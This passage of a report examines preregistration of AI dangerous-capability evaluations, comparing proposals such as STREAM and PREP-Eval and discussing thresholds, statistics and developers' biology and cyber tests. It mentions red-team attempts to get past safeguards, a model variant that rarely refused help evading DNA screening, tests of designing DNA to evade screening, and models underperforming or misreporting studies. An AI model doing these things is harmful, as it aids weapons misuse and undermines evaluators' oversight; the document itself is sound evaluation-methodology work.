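These comparisons count results, so they only indirectly show whether reviewers improved the designs. Reviewers who see a plan early can ask for a larger sample or a better control group, but after the study they can only criticise what the researchers did. Toth and colleagues found that 72% of preregistered studies explained their choice of sample size, compared with 29% of others, but studies that gave an explanation did not have larger samples. Writing a plan may therefore make researchers explain a design without improving it. The case for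 early review rests more on reasoning about what reviewers can change than on measurement, although some machine learning venues have since adopted the format.

### Conditions under which registration worked

The journals' sanction worked because editors could apply it easily and investigators had much to lose. An editor can confirm in a minute that a trial has a registration number and a date. Comparing registered outcomes with reported ones took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial, and no journal threatened to reject a paper over a mismatch. Investigators began registering trials, but had much less reason to report the outcomes they had registered. A similar rule for AI testing would need a different enforcer, since developers publish system cards without a journal's approval.

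A plan must also be specific enough for readers to see when the paper departs from it. In one hepatitis trial, the investigators had planned to report how many patients were free of detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended. The paper instead gave a figure for the fourth week of treatment, when patients were still taking the drugs. The journal's editors confused the two and told reporters that the COMPare team had made an error. Because the plan named the time point, the team could show that the planned result was missing. Templates may help researchers write plans this specific. Claesen and colleagues did not have to set aside any of the seven plans written with a template, though the researchers who used one may have been more careful anyway.

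Finally, someone has to compare the plan with the report. In 2023 Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 16 new findings from four laboratories. UC Santa Barbara, home to one of the laboratories, announced that the six-year project had used preregistration, large samples and faithful replication, and that the findings had replicated at a high rate. Because the laboratories used these practices together, even a sound version of the study could not have shown what preregistration contributed.

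The paper stated that its analyses were preregistered. Two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, challenged it, and the journal investigated for more than seven months, according to the blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), says that the measures and analyses behind the main claim had not been preregistered, and cites "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The retraction is little evidence of whether preregistration makes findings more reliable, but it shows that a paper about good research practice could pass peer review with a false statement about its own preregistration.

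Catching such errors takes outside critics a lot of work. Goldacre and colleagues gave up their plan to keep monitoring the journals because of the workload and the rejected letters. They point out that a journal could do the same check with less effort, since an editor who notices a discrepancy can ask the authors to explain it.

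## What the proposals ask testers to declare

AI testers have several proposals for what to declare but no agreed list, whereas medical editors agreed on 20 items for every trial record. Some researchers want developers to defend the assumptions behind their tests. Others want a statement of what each score would mean, or a complete plan for the test, from its purpose to its statistics. The proposals also differ over who should receive this information and whether it is due before the test.

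### The assumptions behind a test

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) is an early proposal to regulators, written at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under this proposal, a developer that uses test results to argue that a model is safe must publish the assumptions behind that argument and justify each one. Outside experts then review the justifications. The developer may withhold anything that would be dangerous to publish, such as an item that would alert attackers to a new method.

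For a model that already exists, Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions: that the testers have considered every relevant threat, that the test tasks are a good substitute for the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. The assumption about tasks is demanding, because a low score is reassuring only if a model must be able to do the test task to do the dangerous one. Heron's testers would have to argue that a model that fails on their practice networks cannot break into a real company by a route those networks lack. Heron's test plan lists the networks, the number of attempts and the cut-off, but not this argument, so testers could follow the plan exactly and still be testing the wrong thing.

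Developers also use tests to predict what their next models will be able to do, and Barnett and Thiergart add seven assumptions for this use. One is that warning signs appear early enough for testers to notice them before the dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot yet justify several of the ten assumptions. They are most doubtful about models that might cause harm on their own, since such a model could find methods that no human tester has thought of.

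They would also let regulators halt development if tests reveal an unacceptable danger or if the developer's justifications are inadequate. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes the scheme stricter than the later proposals.

But Barnett and Thiergart set no date for the declaration and do not mention preregistration. A developer could run its tests before writing down its assumptions. If its model had done badly on laboratory troubleshooting and well on everything else, the developer could argue that troubleshooting was the skill that mattered.

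### What a score would mean

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, includes two criteria on what the testers had decided in advance. They are among 28 criteria for judging a system card or similar report, which earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. McCaslin and colleagues, who include researchers at METR, SecureBio and GovAI, consulted 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies on the standard.

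One criterion applies to each test separately. To earn half a point, the report must say whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability. To earn the full point, it must also give the relevant score ranges, justify them, and state whether the testers chose them before or after running the test.

McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a completed declaration. Their imaginary testers registered in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, because science undergraduates score 60%. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence of danger and would lead to further testing. The testers deliberately gave a low score more weight than a high one because the test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory.

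The other criterion applies to the report's overall conclusion about risk. A developer gets half a point for saying what evidence could have changed that conclusion, and the full point if it also says whether it had registered this interpretation, "either as a public statement, or as shared with a credible third party".

In the model answer, the developer sends its rule to AISI and to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before testing begins. It will move the model to a higher risk level if at least three of these five conditions hold:

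- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- AI help raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal tests find a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel say the model needs stricter safeguards.

Writing down this decision rule exposes its weaknesses. A model could beat experts on every benchmark and raise novices' performance by 60 points, yet stay at the lower risk level because it met only two conditions. An institute that received the rule before the test could object to this. If the institute first saw the rule alongside the results, the developer would have much less reason to change the rule. The rule also leaves room for judgement, since somebody has to decide which increases in threat are "major".

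Under this criterion, a report earns the full point for stating *whether* the developer registered its interpretation in advance, so a developer that admits it registered nothing scores as well as one that sent its rule to AISI. The reporting template that comes with the standard offers both "was" and "was not" as answers. McCaslin and colleagues clearly want developers to register, and argue that this would stop them from changing their interpretation after seeing the results, but the standard does not require it. A reader who sees full marks must still look up which answer the developer gave.

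STREAM also does not require testers to say when they made most of their choices. It requires a detailed account of elicitation, including prompts, tools, limits on computing time and attempts to get around safeguards, but testers can write this account after the tests. They must justify their choice of summary score, but need not say when they chose it. Of the seven choices that could have brought Heron under its threshold, STREAM would require a date for only one, the cut-off.

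McCaslin and colleagues do not define a credible third party or say how long before the test it must receive the rule. They do name government institutes such as AISI as suitable recipients of hazardous details. A developer can leave such details out of its public report without losing points, as long as it gives them to an independent body and includes a statement from that body in the report.

### A plan for the whole test

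In 2025, the US research organisation RAND published broader advice by Patricia Paskov and colleagues, with recommendations for benchmarks, uplift trials and evaluations in general. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the checklist by Paskov and colleagues includes preregistering the analysis, specifying prompting techniques and computing budgets, and providing baseline scores for comparison.

Paskov also helped to write *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a much more detailed procedure. It notes that the RAND recommendations treat preregistration as a gold standard, but criticizes RAND, STREAM and AISI for giving few details on how to do it. The paper adapts its procedure from CRISP-DM, a standard method from the late 1990s for data-mining projects. Its ten authors work at universities, the Alan Turing Institute and the European Commission's AI Office, and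 those at the Commission wrote in a personal capacity.

The procedure has six phases, and the first three come before the test:

1. **Goals and objectives.** Testers state why they are running the test and what would count as success. They identify the model and its version, list their budget, staff and deadlines, and consider whether their own expectations could bias the design.
2. **Evaluation design.** They choose the tests and justify the choice by more than popularity. They also specify the analysis, including the metrics and how they will measure uncertainty.
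3. **Project plan.** They combine these decisions into one document. At step 3.2 they submit it to a repository that records the date.
4. **Data collection.** They run pilot tests if they need them, then the full test.
5. **Data analysis.** They explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. **Conclusions and review.** At step 6.4 they file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

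The registration may be public or private. Testers may also remove "details that are sensitive or irrelevant for the registration", such as the names of team members. Carro and colleagues do not say who decides what is sensitive. The omission matters more for biological weapons tests than for most others, because the tasks themselves may be sensitive.

Writing a dated plan after finishing the experiment defeats its purpose. To guard against this, Carro and colleagues suggest letting a reviewer or oversight body require small changes to the plan. These changes are easy to make before testing starts, but a team that had secretly finished would have to run its test again.

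The later phases give testers a good deal of freedom. They run pilot tests after registration and may change the plan in response. At step 5.1 they look through the full data, and may then revise the analysis or exclude data points. They must document each change, and readers will need the final report's list of departures from the plan to work out which results are still confirmatory.

Two gaps are more serious for dangerous capability assessments. The checklists have no separate item for elicitation, and Carro and colleagues deliberately leave out how to use the results when deciding whether to deploy a model. Their "success criteria" mainly concern whether the evaluation worked, such as whether its margin of error was small enough. A team could therefore complete every step without declaring a capability threshold or a decision rule.

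One of the worked examples from Carro and colleagues shows why precise wording matters. In 2023 Casper and colleagues published a method for generating prompts that lead GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to make false statements. They had not publicly registered a plan, so Carro and colleagues reconstructed one from the finished paper. The target in the reconstructed plan is to raise the share of false statements from about 30% to more than 70%, and the method reached 74%. Because the plan was written after the result, it is not evidence that the target was set in advance.

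The same plan says the prompts should be "sufficiently diverse" but gives no measure of diversity. The prompts were mostly about a few political subjects, such as Republicans, Democrats and Russia. Carro and colleagues could conclude only that the numerical target had been met and that the prompts' diversity was in doubt. If the plan had set a minimum number of subjects, readers could have judged whether the method passed.

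Five of the six worked examples in *PREP-Eval* apply the procedure to existing studies, and the sixth is hypothetical. The examples therefore show that the forms can describe a variety of evaluations, but not how testers would behave if they had to register first.

Carro and colleagues designed their procedure mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and doubt that it covers everything a large laboratory must do for a frontier model. They advise against using it for purely exploratory work, for routine tests with settled methods, or on very short timelines, and they say that uplift trials may need a different protocol. They consider it most valuable when results will serve as evidence in audits and other high-stakes decisions. Tests of a frontier model before release are often both high-stakes and rushed, so this advice gives reasons both for and against using the procedure there.

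### Recipients and dates

A fourth proposal, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), draws on a preregistered review of 52 papers on how to evaluate AI systems. It turns their recommendations into a framework that covers an evaluation from design to publication. Before a run, testers would commit to the results, subgroups and comparisons they will report, and to how they will disclose uncertainty. During the run, they would log each departure from the plan, with the time and reason. The framework also mentions hash commitments, short codes that fix the contents of a secret plan without revealing them.

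Reuel and colleagues then built a public website that collects evaluation results, but they left out most of these advance commitments because they thought testers would not adopt a tool that made them enter unpublished information. They expect separate preregistration systems to hold the plans.

| Proposal | What testers declare | Who receives it | When | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
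| *Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart | Assumptions that connect the test to a claim of safety, with reasons | The public and expert reviewers | No date set | Number of attempts, analysis, and whether the assumptions came before the scores |
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | What scores would mean, and what evidence would change the conclusion | The public, or a credible third party | Before the test if the developer chooses to register; otherwise in the report | Who is credible, and when testers chose the tasks and elicitation |
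| *PREP-Eval*, by Carro and colleagues | Goals, model, tests, analysis and resources | A dated repository, public or private | Before data collection | Elicitation, the decision rule, and who runs the repository |
| *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues | Planned results, comparisons and disclosure of uncertainty | Separate preregistration systems | Before the run | Who would run those systems |

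The proposals use similar terms but differ in what they require. A developer could satisfy *PREP-Eval* without saying which score would be dangerous, and could satisfy STREAM without fixing its tasks in advance. A plan for a dangerous capability assessment would need the assumptions from *Declare and Justify*, the score ranges from STREAM and the dated filing from *PREP-Eval*. It would also need to commit to how testers will elicit the model's capabilities, which *PREP-Eval* does not require and STREAM covers only after testing.

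Some of the proposals also share authors, so their number is weaker evidence of consensus than it appears. Paskov worked on both the RAND advice and *PREP-Eval*, and Anka Reuel worked on both *PREP-Eval* and *Evaluation Cards*.

"Before the test" is also harder to define for an AI model than for a drug. A clinical trial clearly starts when the first patient enrols, but a developer may test early versions of a model for months, and so have a good idea of the final score when it files a plan. Carro and colleagues come closest to dealing with this by suggesting that teams specify at the outset which tests they will use to track progress during development and which they will save for the finished model. None of the proposals requires developers to disclose, when they register, the scores they have already seen.

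### Evidence of adoption

AISI has said that it uses preregistration in its own work. Carro and colleagues report that in 2024 the institute described it as a way to speed up evaluations while maintaining their quality. This helps answer the objection that registration takes too much time. Writing the analysis plan early means doing some of the work sooner, and may save a team from discovering after an expensive test that it has too little data. But AISI's statement does not show that outsiders can see the plans or compare them with the results.

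In June 2026, the website described in *Evaluation Cards* covered 635 benchmarks, 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. Each benchmark's record has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and Reuel and colleagues report that 0.0% of the records had anything in it. This figure does not show that nobody preregisters evaluations.

The website fills its records automatically, mainly from two databases, one describing benchmarks and the other storing results. Neither has a field for a registered plan, so the import had nothing to copy even if a plan existed. A second field, which records whether a benchmark or model is still maintained, was also 0.0% full. Every benchmark is either maintained or not, so that field is empty because data is missing.

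The figure is also a poor guide to preregistration because the field describes a benchmark, which many testers may use on hundreds of models. Testers would normally register a plan for a particular test of a particular model. Most of the benchmarks also measure general abilities, so even a complete set of links would reveal little about dangerous capability assessments.

The same problem affects Reuel and colleagues' finding that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation, or three of 28 fields. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching entry in the database of descriptions, so the median benchmark had no entry to draw on. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with an entry and 11% complete for the rest. Much of the apparent gap in documentation therefore comes from missing database entries.

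Their findings on individual results are somewhat more informative. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported a result for the same model and benchmark. In those cases, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Some settings may have been lost during import, which would exaggerate the problem. But if the published accounts really omit this much, a registered plan would be of limited use, because readers could not check whether the testers had followed it.

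In a count of 29 published assurance case studies from Singapore, only three let a reader work out the decision rule, meaning which results would have led to which conclusions. The person who did the count sells a registration tool, and so has a commercial interest in finding that such rules are rare.

There is less evidence for system cards. McCaslin and colleagues tested their criteria on several existing reports and had five people score two of them to see whether the scorers agreed. The paper does not print those scores, and its chart of a graded report is a made-up illustration. The nearest substitute is the finding by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti that none of three reports included a concrete account of what would have changed its conclusions. STREAM requires roughly that for half a point on its criterion about the overall conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report open to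 independent scrutiny only if it earns full marks on all 28 criteria.

Carro and colleagues looked at more recent cards from the largest developers, including those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They found very little explanation of why the developers had chosen particular tests or whether they had run others and left them out, both of which a registered plan would reveal.

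*PREP-Eval* does not yet have a repository for plans and results. Carro and colleagues say somebody will need to maintain one, but leave open who would receive the plans and how to handle trade secrets and hazardous information. Reuel and colleagues intend to link their records to *PREP-Eval* registrations once a registration system exists.

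## Fixing the tasks, thresholds and decision rule

Before they run anything, testers can register most of their plan, including the threat, the tasks, the scoring and the decision rule. Elicitation is the exception, because they have to adjust prompts and tools as they learn how the model behaves.

### The threat and the claim

A plan needs a claim that a test could show to be false, and "Heron is dangerous" is too vague for that. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests specifying the harmful outcome, the actor and its existing resources, the bottleneck the model removes, the resulting change in speed, scale or expertise, and the remaining obstacles. For Heron, the claim might be that a criminal group with money but no skilled hackers could use the model to take over the network of a mid-sized company that keeps its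 software up to date.

The actor matters because the same information helps some people more than others. An explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to someone without centrifuges. Anthropic therefore has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. A test with novices can provide a lot of evidence about whether a model has reached CB-1, but almost none about CB-2.

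### Tasks, scoring and baselines

The plan should list the held-out tasks, or state how testers will draw them, and give the only grounds for excluding a task. Heron's testers could draw 40 networks at random from a pool of 70 and exclude a network only if a human expert who knows the way in cannot break into it. Someone who has not seen Heron's scores should make that check.

The testers also have to say whether their conclusion covers only those 40 networks or all networks like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the tested set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across all similar cases "generalized accuracy". A claim about companies in general is about generalized accuracy, so its margin of error must allow for the chance that the testers drew unusually hard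 or easy networks.

Graders need testing too. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, a model designs pieces of DNA meant to get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order, and an automatic grader marks the designs. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, it warned that the grader may reject some valid designs and pass others that would not produce a working virus. It published the score anyway and said it intended to drop the test. To catch such faults, a plan can require testers to compare the grader's marks with those of human experts on sample answers before the final run.

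Even a software update to a test can change its results. Anthropic revised its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful, and both models scored far above the expert average of 0.221. But a shift of that size could determine whether a model near a threshold crosses it.

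A comparison between a model and people depends on the resources each had, so the plan should state both budgets and why they are fair. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model receives a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, but no explanation of what the scores mean. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Dyno Therapeutics had given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. The people had two to three hours, while the models had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (units of text). *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimates that the people had two to ten times the models' resources, since the tokens cost about $50 and such a researcher earns $150–250 an hour.

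Anthropic gave each model eight attempts at the RNA problem and judged it by the average. One of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts beat the best human at prediction. Whether that matters depends on the threat, since an attacker who can recognise a good design needs only one. The plan therefore has to specify whether the main score is the average, the best attempt, or the share of tasks solved at least once.

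Anthropic handled a change of metric on the RNA test well. It published two new measures that separate recent models better, but kept applying its cut-offs to the original measures. In preregistration terms, the original measures stayed confirmatory and the new ones were exploratory.

Refusals need their own rule, because a model that declines to try a task will otherwise look unable to do it. Anthropic ran some tests on an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Heron's plan could treat any refusal as a missing result, require the task to be repeated with different wording, and declare the whole test invalid if more than 5% of tasks still end in refusal.

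The version under test may also change partway through. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one OpenAI model, including one without biological safeguards. SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported four days later. It had found that an early variant, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused every such request. A plan should therefore specify which version its conclusion covers and which tests the team will repeat if the developer replaces that version.

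### A threshold in words and a score that stands in for it

Developers mostly write their capability thresholds in words. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, covers models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Nobody can measure "meaningfully help" directly, so testers choose a score as a proxy, and the plan has to explain why that proxy is fair.

One exception is the pace of AI research. Google DeepMind dropped the figure "2x" from its threshold, but Anthropic was still using one in September 2026. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below its threshold for automated research partly because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress attributable to AI. Two months later, the evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*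 (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic again decided that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold, and Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected. To prevent such a dispute, a plan must give a number and also say whether to compare the best estimate or the upper end of the range with it.

Anthropic's biology tests have numeric cut-offs, which it calls "benchmarks of notable capability". They are separate from the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds.

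| Test, and the threshold it bears on | Cut-off | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on obtaining a virus (CB-1) | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images (CB-1) | Expert average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA designs that evade screening (CB-1) | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| RNA prediction and design (CB-2) | Better than 75% of the human participants; a higher cut-off is the best participant | Above the first cut-off |
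| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble (CB-2) | Score of an existing protein model, used simply | Above the cut-off |

Mythos 5.1 exceeded a cut-off on four of the five tests, including both tests for CB-2, but Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach CB-2. This is consistent because Anthropic describes the skills in those two tests as "necessary but insufficient" for designing new biological agents. A model that truly lacks a necessary skill cannot design such agents, but a model that has the skill may still be unable to. Such a test can therefore rule the capability out but cannot confirm it, and it provides no reassurance about a model that passes.

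### Ruling in, ruling out and the zone between

A decision rule needs three outcomes. The result may rule the capability in, rule it out, or leave the question open.

Ruling in is the simplest, because a demonstration such as GPT-6 Astra's attack on a browser can be enough.

Ruling out a risk requires an argument. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a relative assessment, which compares a new model with an older one, can provide that argument even if the two are equally capable, as long as they have the same safeguards. A bottleneck assessment depends on identifying the right bottleneck. A threat simulation doesn't, but it takes much more work. Anthropic used a relative assessment to place Claude Sonnet 5 below the threshold for automated AI research, because the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This approach takes little work and is usually sensible, but if Anthropic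 was wrong about Mythos 5, it may be wrong about Sonnet 5 too.

The hardest cases are those where it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate a web browser. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* explains that OpenAI treated the model as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic does the same with CB-1, applying the protections even though it finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed the threshold. For CB-2, however, it classed Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as below the threshold but restricted access to their biology research abilities more tightly than it had for weaker models.

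So uncertainty about CB-1 counts as crossing the threshold, while uncertainty about CB-2 leads to a partial response. Both policies are defensible, but a reader could not have predicted the second from the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (2026) raises the related criticism that developers make many of their real decisions before a model clearly crosses a threshold. It proposes keeping the thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model has removed particular bottlenecks.

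Heron's plan has the same weakness. Its testers set the cut-off at 8 of 40 networks because they considered a 20% success rate dangerous. But a model whose true rate is exactly 20% will take control of 7 or fewer networks about 44% of the time, and the developer would then treat it as below the threshold. A score of 3 or fewer is much more reassuring, because such a model would score that low only about 3% of the time. A better plan would use both 8 and 3 as cut-offs.

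| Networks taken over, out of 40 | Conclusion | Action stated in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | Ruled in | Stricter safeguards before release |
| 4 to 7 | Open | Stricter safeguards for now, and a second test on 60 new networks |
| 3 or fewer | Ruled out, for networks like these and with these tools | Ordinary safeguards; test again when the model or its tools change |

Heron took over 6 of the 40 networks, which the first version of the plan counted as below the threshold. Under this rule, the result falls in the middle range. It is compatible with a true success rate as high as 27%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The rule can also produce a false alarm, because a model with a true rate of 12% would take over at least 8 networks about one time in ten. The developer would then bear some needless burden, but that is a better error than releasing a dangerous model.

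The middle row must name an action, or a developer in a hurry will choose one. If the plan only calls for "further testing", the release date may arrive before that testing is finished. The plan should state what happens to the model in the meantime and how the testers will combine the two sets of results. It should also limit the number of further rounds, because otherwise the testers could keep testing until they got a low score.

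### What no successes can show

Suppose instead that Heron takes over none of the networks. How much that proves depends on how many networks there were.

If the model succeeds on each independent task with probability *p*, its chance of failing all *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The bound is about 26% for 10 tasks and about 9.5% for 30. A model with a true success rate above the bound would fail every task less than 5% of the time.

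| Tasks, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 149 | Just under 2% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

A developer that wants to say "Heron succeeds less than 10% of the time" can do so if the model fails all 30 tasks in a test. Ten tasks are too few, even if the model fails every one. Testers can work this out before they begin, and they should add tasks if even the best possible result could not support the planned conclusion.

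The threat determines how low the bound must be. A criminal group can attack many companies, and if each attack has a 2% chance of success, the group has a 64% chance of getting into at least one of 50. Heron's testers would need 149 straight failures to put the success rate below 2%. In biology, testers may not be able to run that many trials, because one realistic task can occupy experts for days. If they run only ten tasks, they should report that they found no evidence of the capability in those ten, not that they ruled it out.

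The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 30 networks all run the same software, a gap in Heron's knowledge about one flaw can account for every failure. The nine overlapping tests in Google DeepMind's safety case have a similar problem.

A larger sample does not correct for tasks that represent the threat badly. If the practice networks have no employees who might open a malicious email, 299 failures put a tight bound on Heron's success against such networks, but may understate the threat to real companies. Tasks can also overstate a threat. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial in which AI help made no significant difference to completing the work. The studies differed in more than the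 task, so they do not contradict each other, but enlarging the first would only have given a more precise estimate of the effect on writing protocols.

### Tests that have become too easy

A test can no longer rule out a capability once every new model passes it. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the expert average on the virology questions. A low score would still be informative, but no developer now expects its strongest model to get one. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had reached the ceiling of many of the company's evaluations. By then, Anthropic had adopted a new version of its safety policy, which puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

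The Frontier Model Forum's remedy is to write harder versions of the tasks or find new ones. Progress has been slow for CB-2, the most serious biological threshold. According to the review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 was the RNA problem, introduced in May 2026.

New tests pose a different problem, because nobody yet knows what score should cause concern. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms, run the instruments and recover from mistakes without help. OpenAI said it did not yet have an "indicative threshold" for this test. It rightly calls the simulation exploratory, along with another test in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. This leaves the tests that are hard enough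 to be informative without a threshold, and many of the tests that have one are too easy.

A plan can prepare for this by specifying when a test expires. Testers might state that if a model passes a rule-out test, they will not cite the test as reassurance for that model or its successors, and will replace it with a harder one. For a new test, they could register a provisional cut-off and justify it with the scores of human experts. The cut-off may prove wrong, but readers can see when it changed.

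### Expert judgment and Claude Mythos 5.2

Developers turned to experts when automated tests were not enough. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked two leading specialists in pandemic science to test whether a version without safeguards would reveal sensitive information about existing or new biological threats. Turner quotes their verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". OpenAI kept the details secret because they could draw attention to dangerous ideas. The verdict did not include a score. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model High in biology, the level below Critical.

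Anthropic's decisions on CB-2 have been similar. It placed Mythos 5 below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists a revision to the threshold. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts rate the model's help on a scale from 0 (no better than a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist (equivalent to a 3), and the third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

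Anthropic then listed four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying. It had already cited two of them for Mythos 5, which rarely produced new ideas and went along with a user's flawed plan. Because these two were on record before Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, they worked much like a preregistered criterion. Anthropic chose the other two after seeing the results for Mythos 5.1, which sometimes misreported what published studies had found and gave unrealistic laboratory plans with too much confidence. The verdict would probably have been the same without the second pair, but a developer that can add a new disqualifying weakness for each model never has to conclude that a model crosses the threshold.

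In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. In the main evidence, which Mowshowitz quotes, teams had 16 hours to develop a scientific plan with the model's help in one of two scenarios, and graders scored their reports. In the scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the scenario on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often cited research of little relevance and treated small variations as new ideas.

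These results show a large one-step improvement in time saved, but the model was still far from the threshold when judged by whether anyone could carry out the resulting plan. Anthropic gave more weight to whether the plan could be carried out, which is closer to the wording of CB-2, since a world-leading specialist would presumably produce a plan that works. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

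There are good reasons to rely on judgment here. A rule based on the automated tests alone might have put Mythos 5.1 over CB-2, and experts who worked with the model found errors that those tests had not revealed, such as guessed doses and quantities wrong by a factor of ten. Experts can also notice a danger that nobody thought to test for. So far, both Mowshowitz and the outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision have reached the same conclusion as Anthropic from the published evidence.

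But they were working from evidence that Anthropic had selected. The review objects that the company may have consulted fewer than ten experts, and that it had not disclosed any outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's biological and chemical abilities, although it had sought one for other risks. With so few experts, the result can depend on how their ratings are summarised. If the chemists' two favourable ratings were both 3, the median of the three ratings is 3 but the mean is 2. Anthropic also suspected that the version its experts used had more pronounced weaknesses than the finished model, which made those weaknesses less reassuring. An earlier exercise had given some evidence for the opposite verdict. Three teams of general biologists used Mythos 5.1 to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease, and graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of two specialist teams.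 Five teams are too few to settle the question, but nobody had said beforehand what such a result would mean.

Anthropic did bring in an outside judge to assess whether Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research. METR (2026) used one main performance test, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate the work, but was not certain. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. An outside opinion is useful, but it too is easier to check if the judge has said in advance what would change it.

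Testers can register a judgment almost as easily as a score. For a test like Anthropic's, the plan could name the fields the experts will come from and require at least nine experts, each rating the model before hearing the others' views. It could set the median as the summary, list which weaknesses would be disqualifying, and state that a median feasibility of 6 out of 10, or a 4 from any two experts, would put the model over CB-2 unless an outside panel disagreed in writing. The figures of 6 and two are arbitrary, and the experts might well propose better ones. With some such figures on record, readers could have judged from the top feasibility score of 3 how far Mythos 5.2 was from the threshold, and from the next model's score how quickly that distance was shrinking.

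## Registering elicitation that must adapt during testing

Heron took over 6 of 40 networks in its first test, and 11 after the testers gave it a file for notes. The testers could not have registered the notes file beforehand, because they did not yet know that Heron loses track of passwords. A plan that specifies every prompt and tool before the testers know the model will often miss improvements like this one, which a determined user might find within days.

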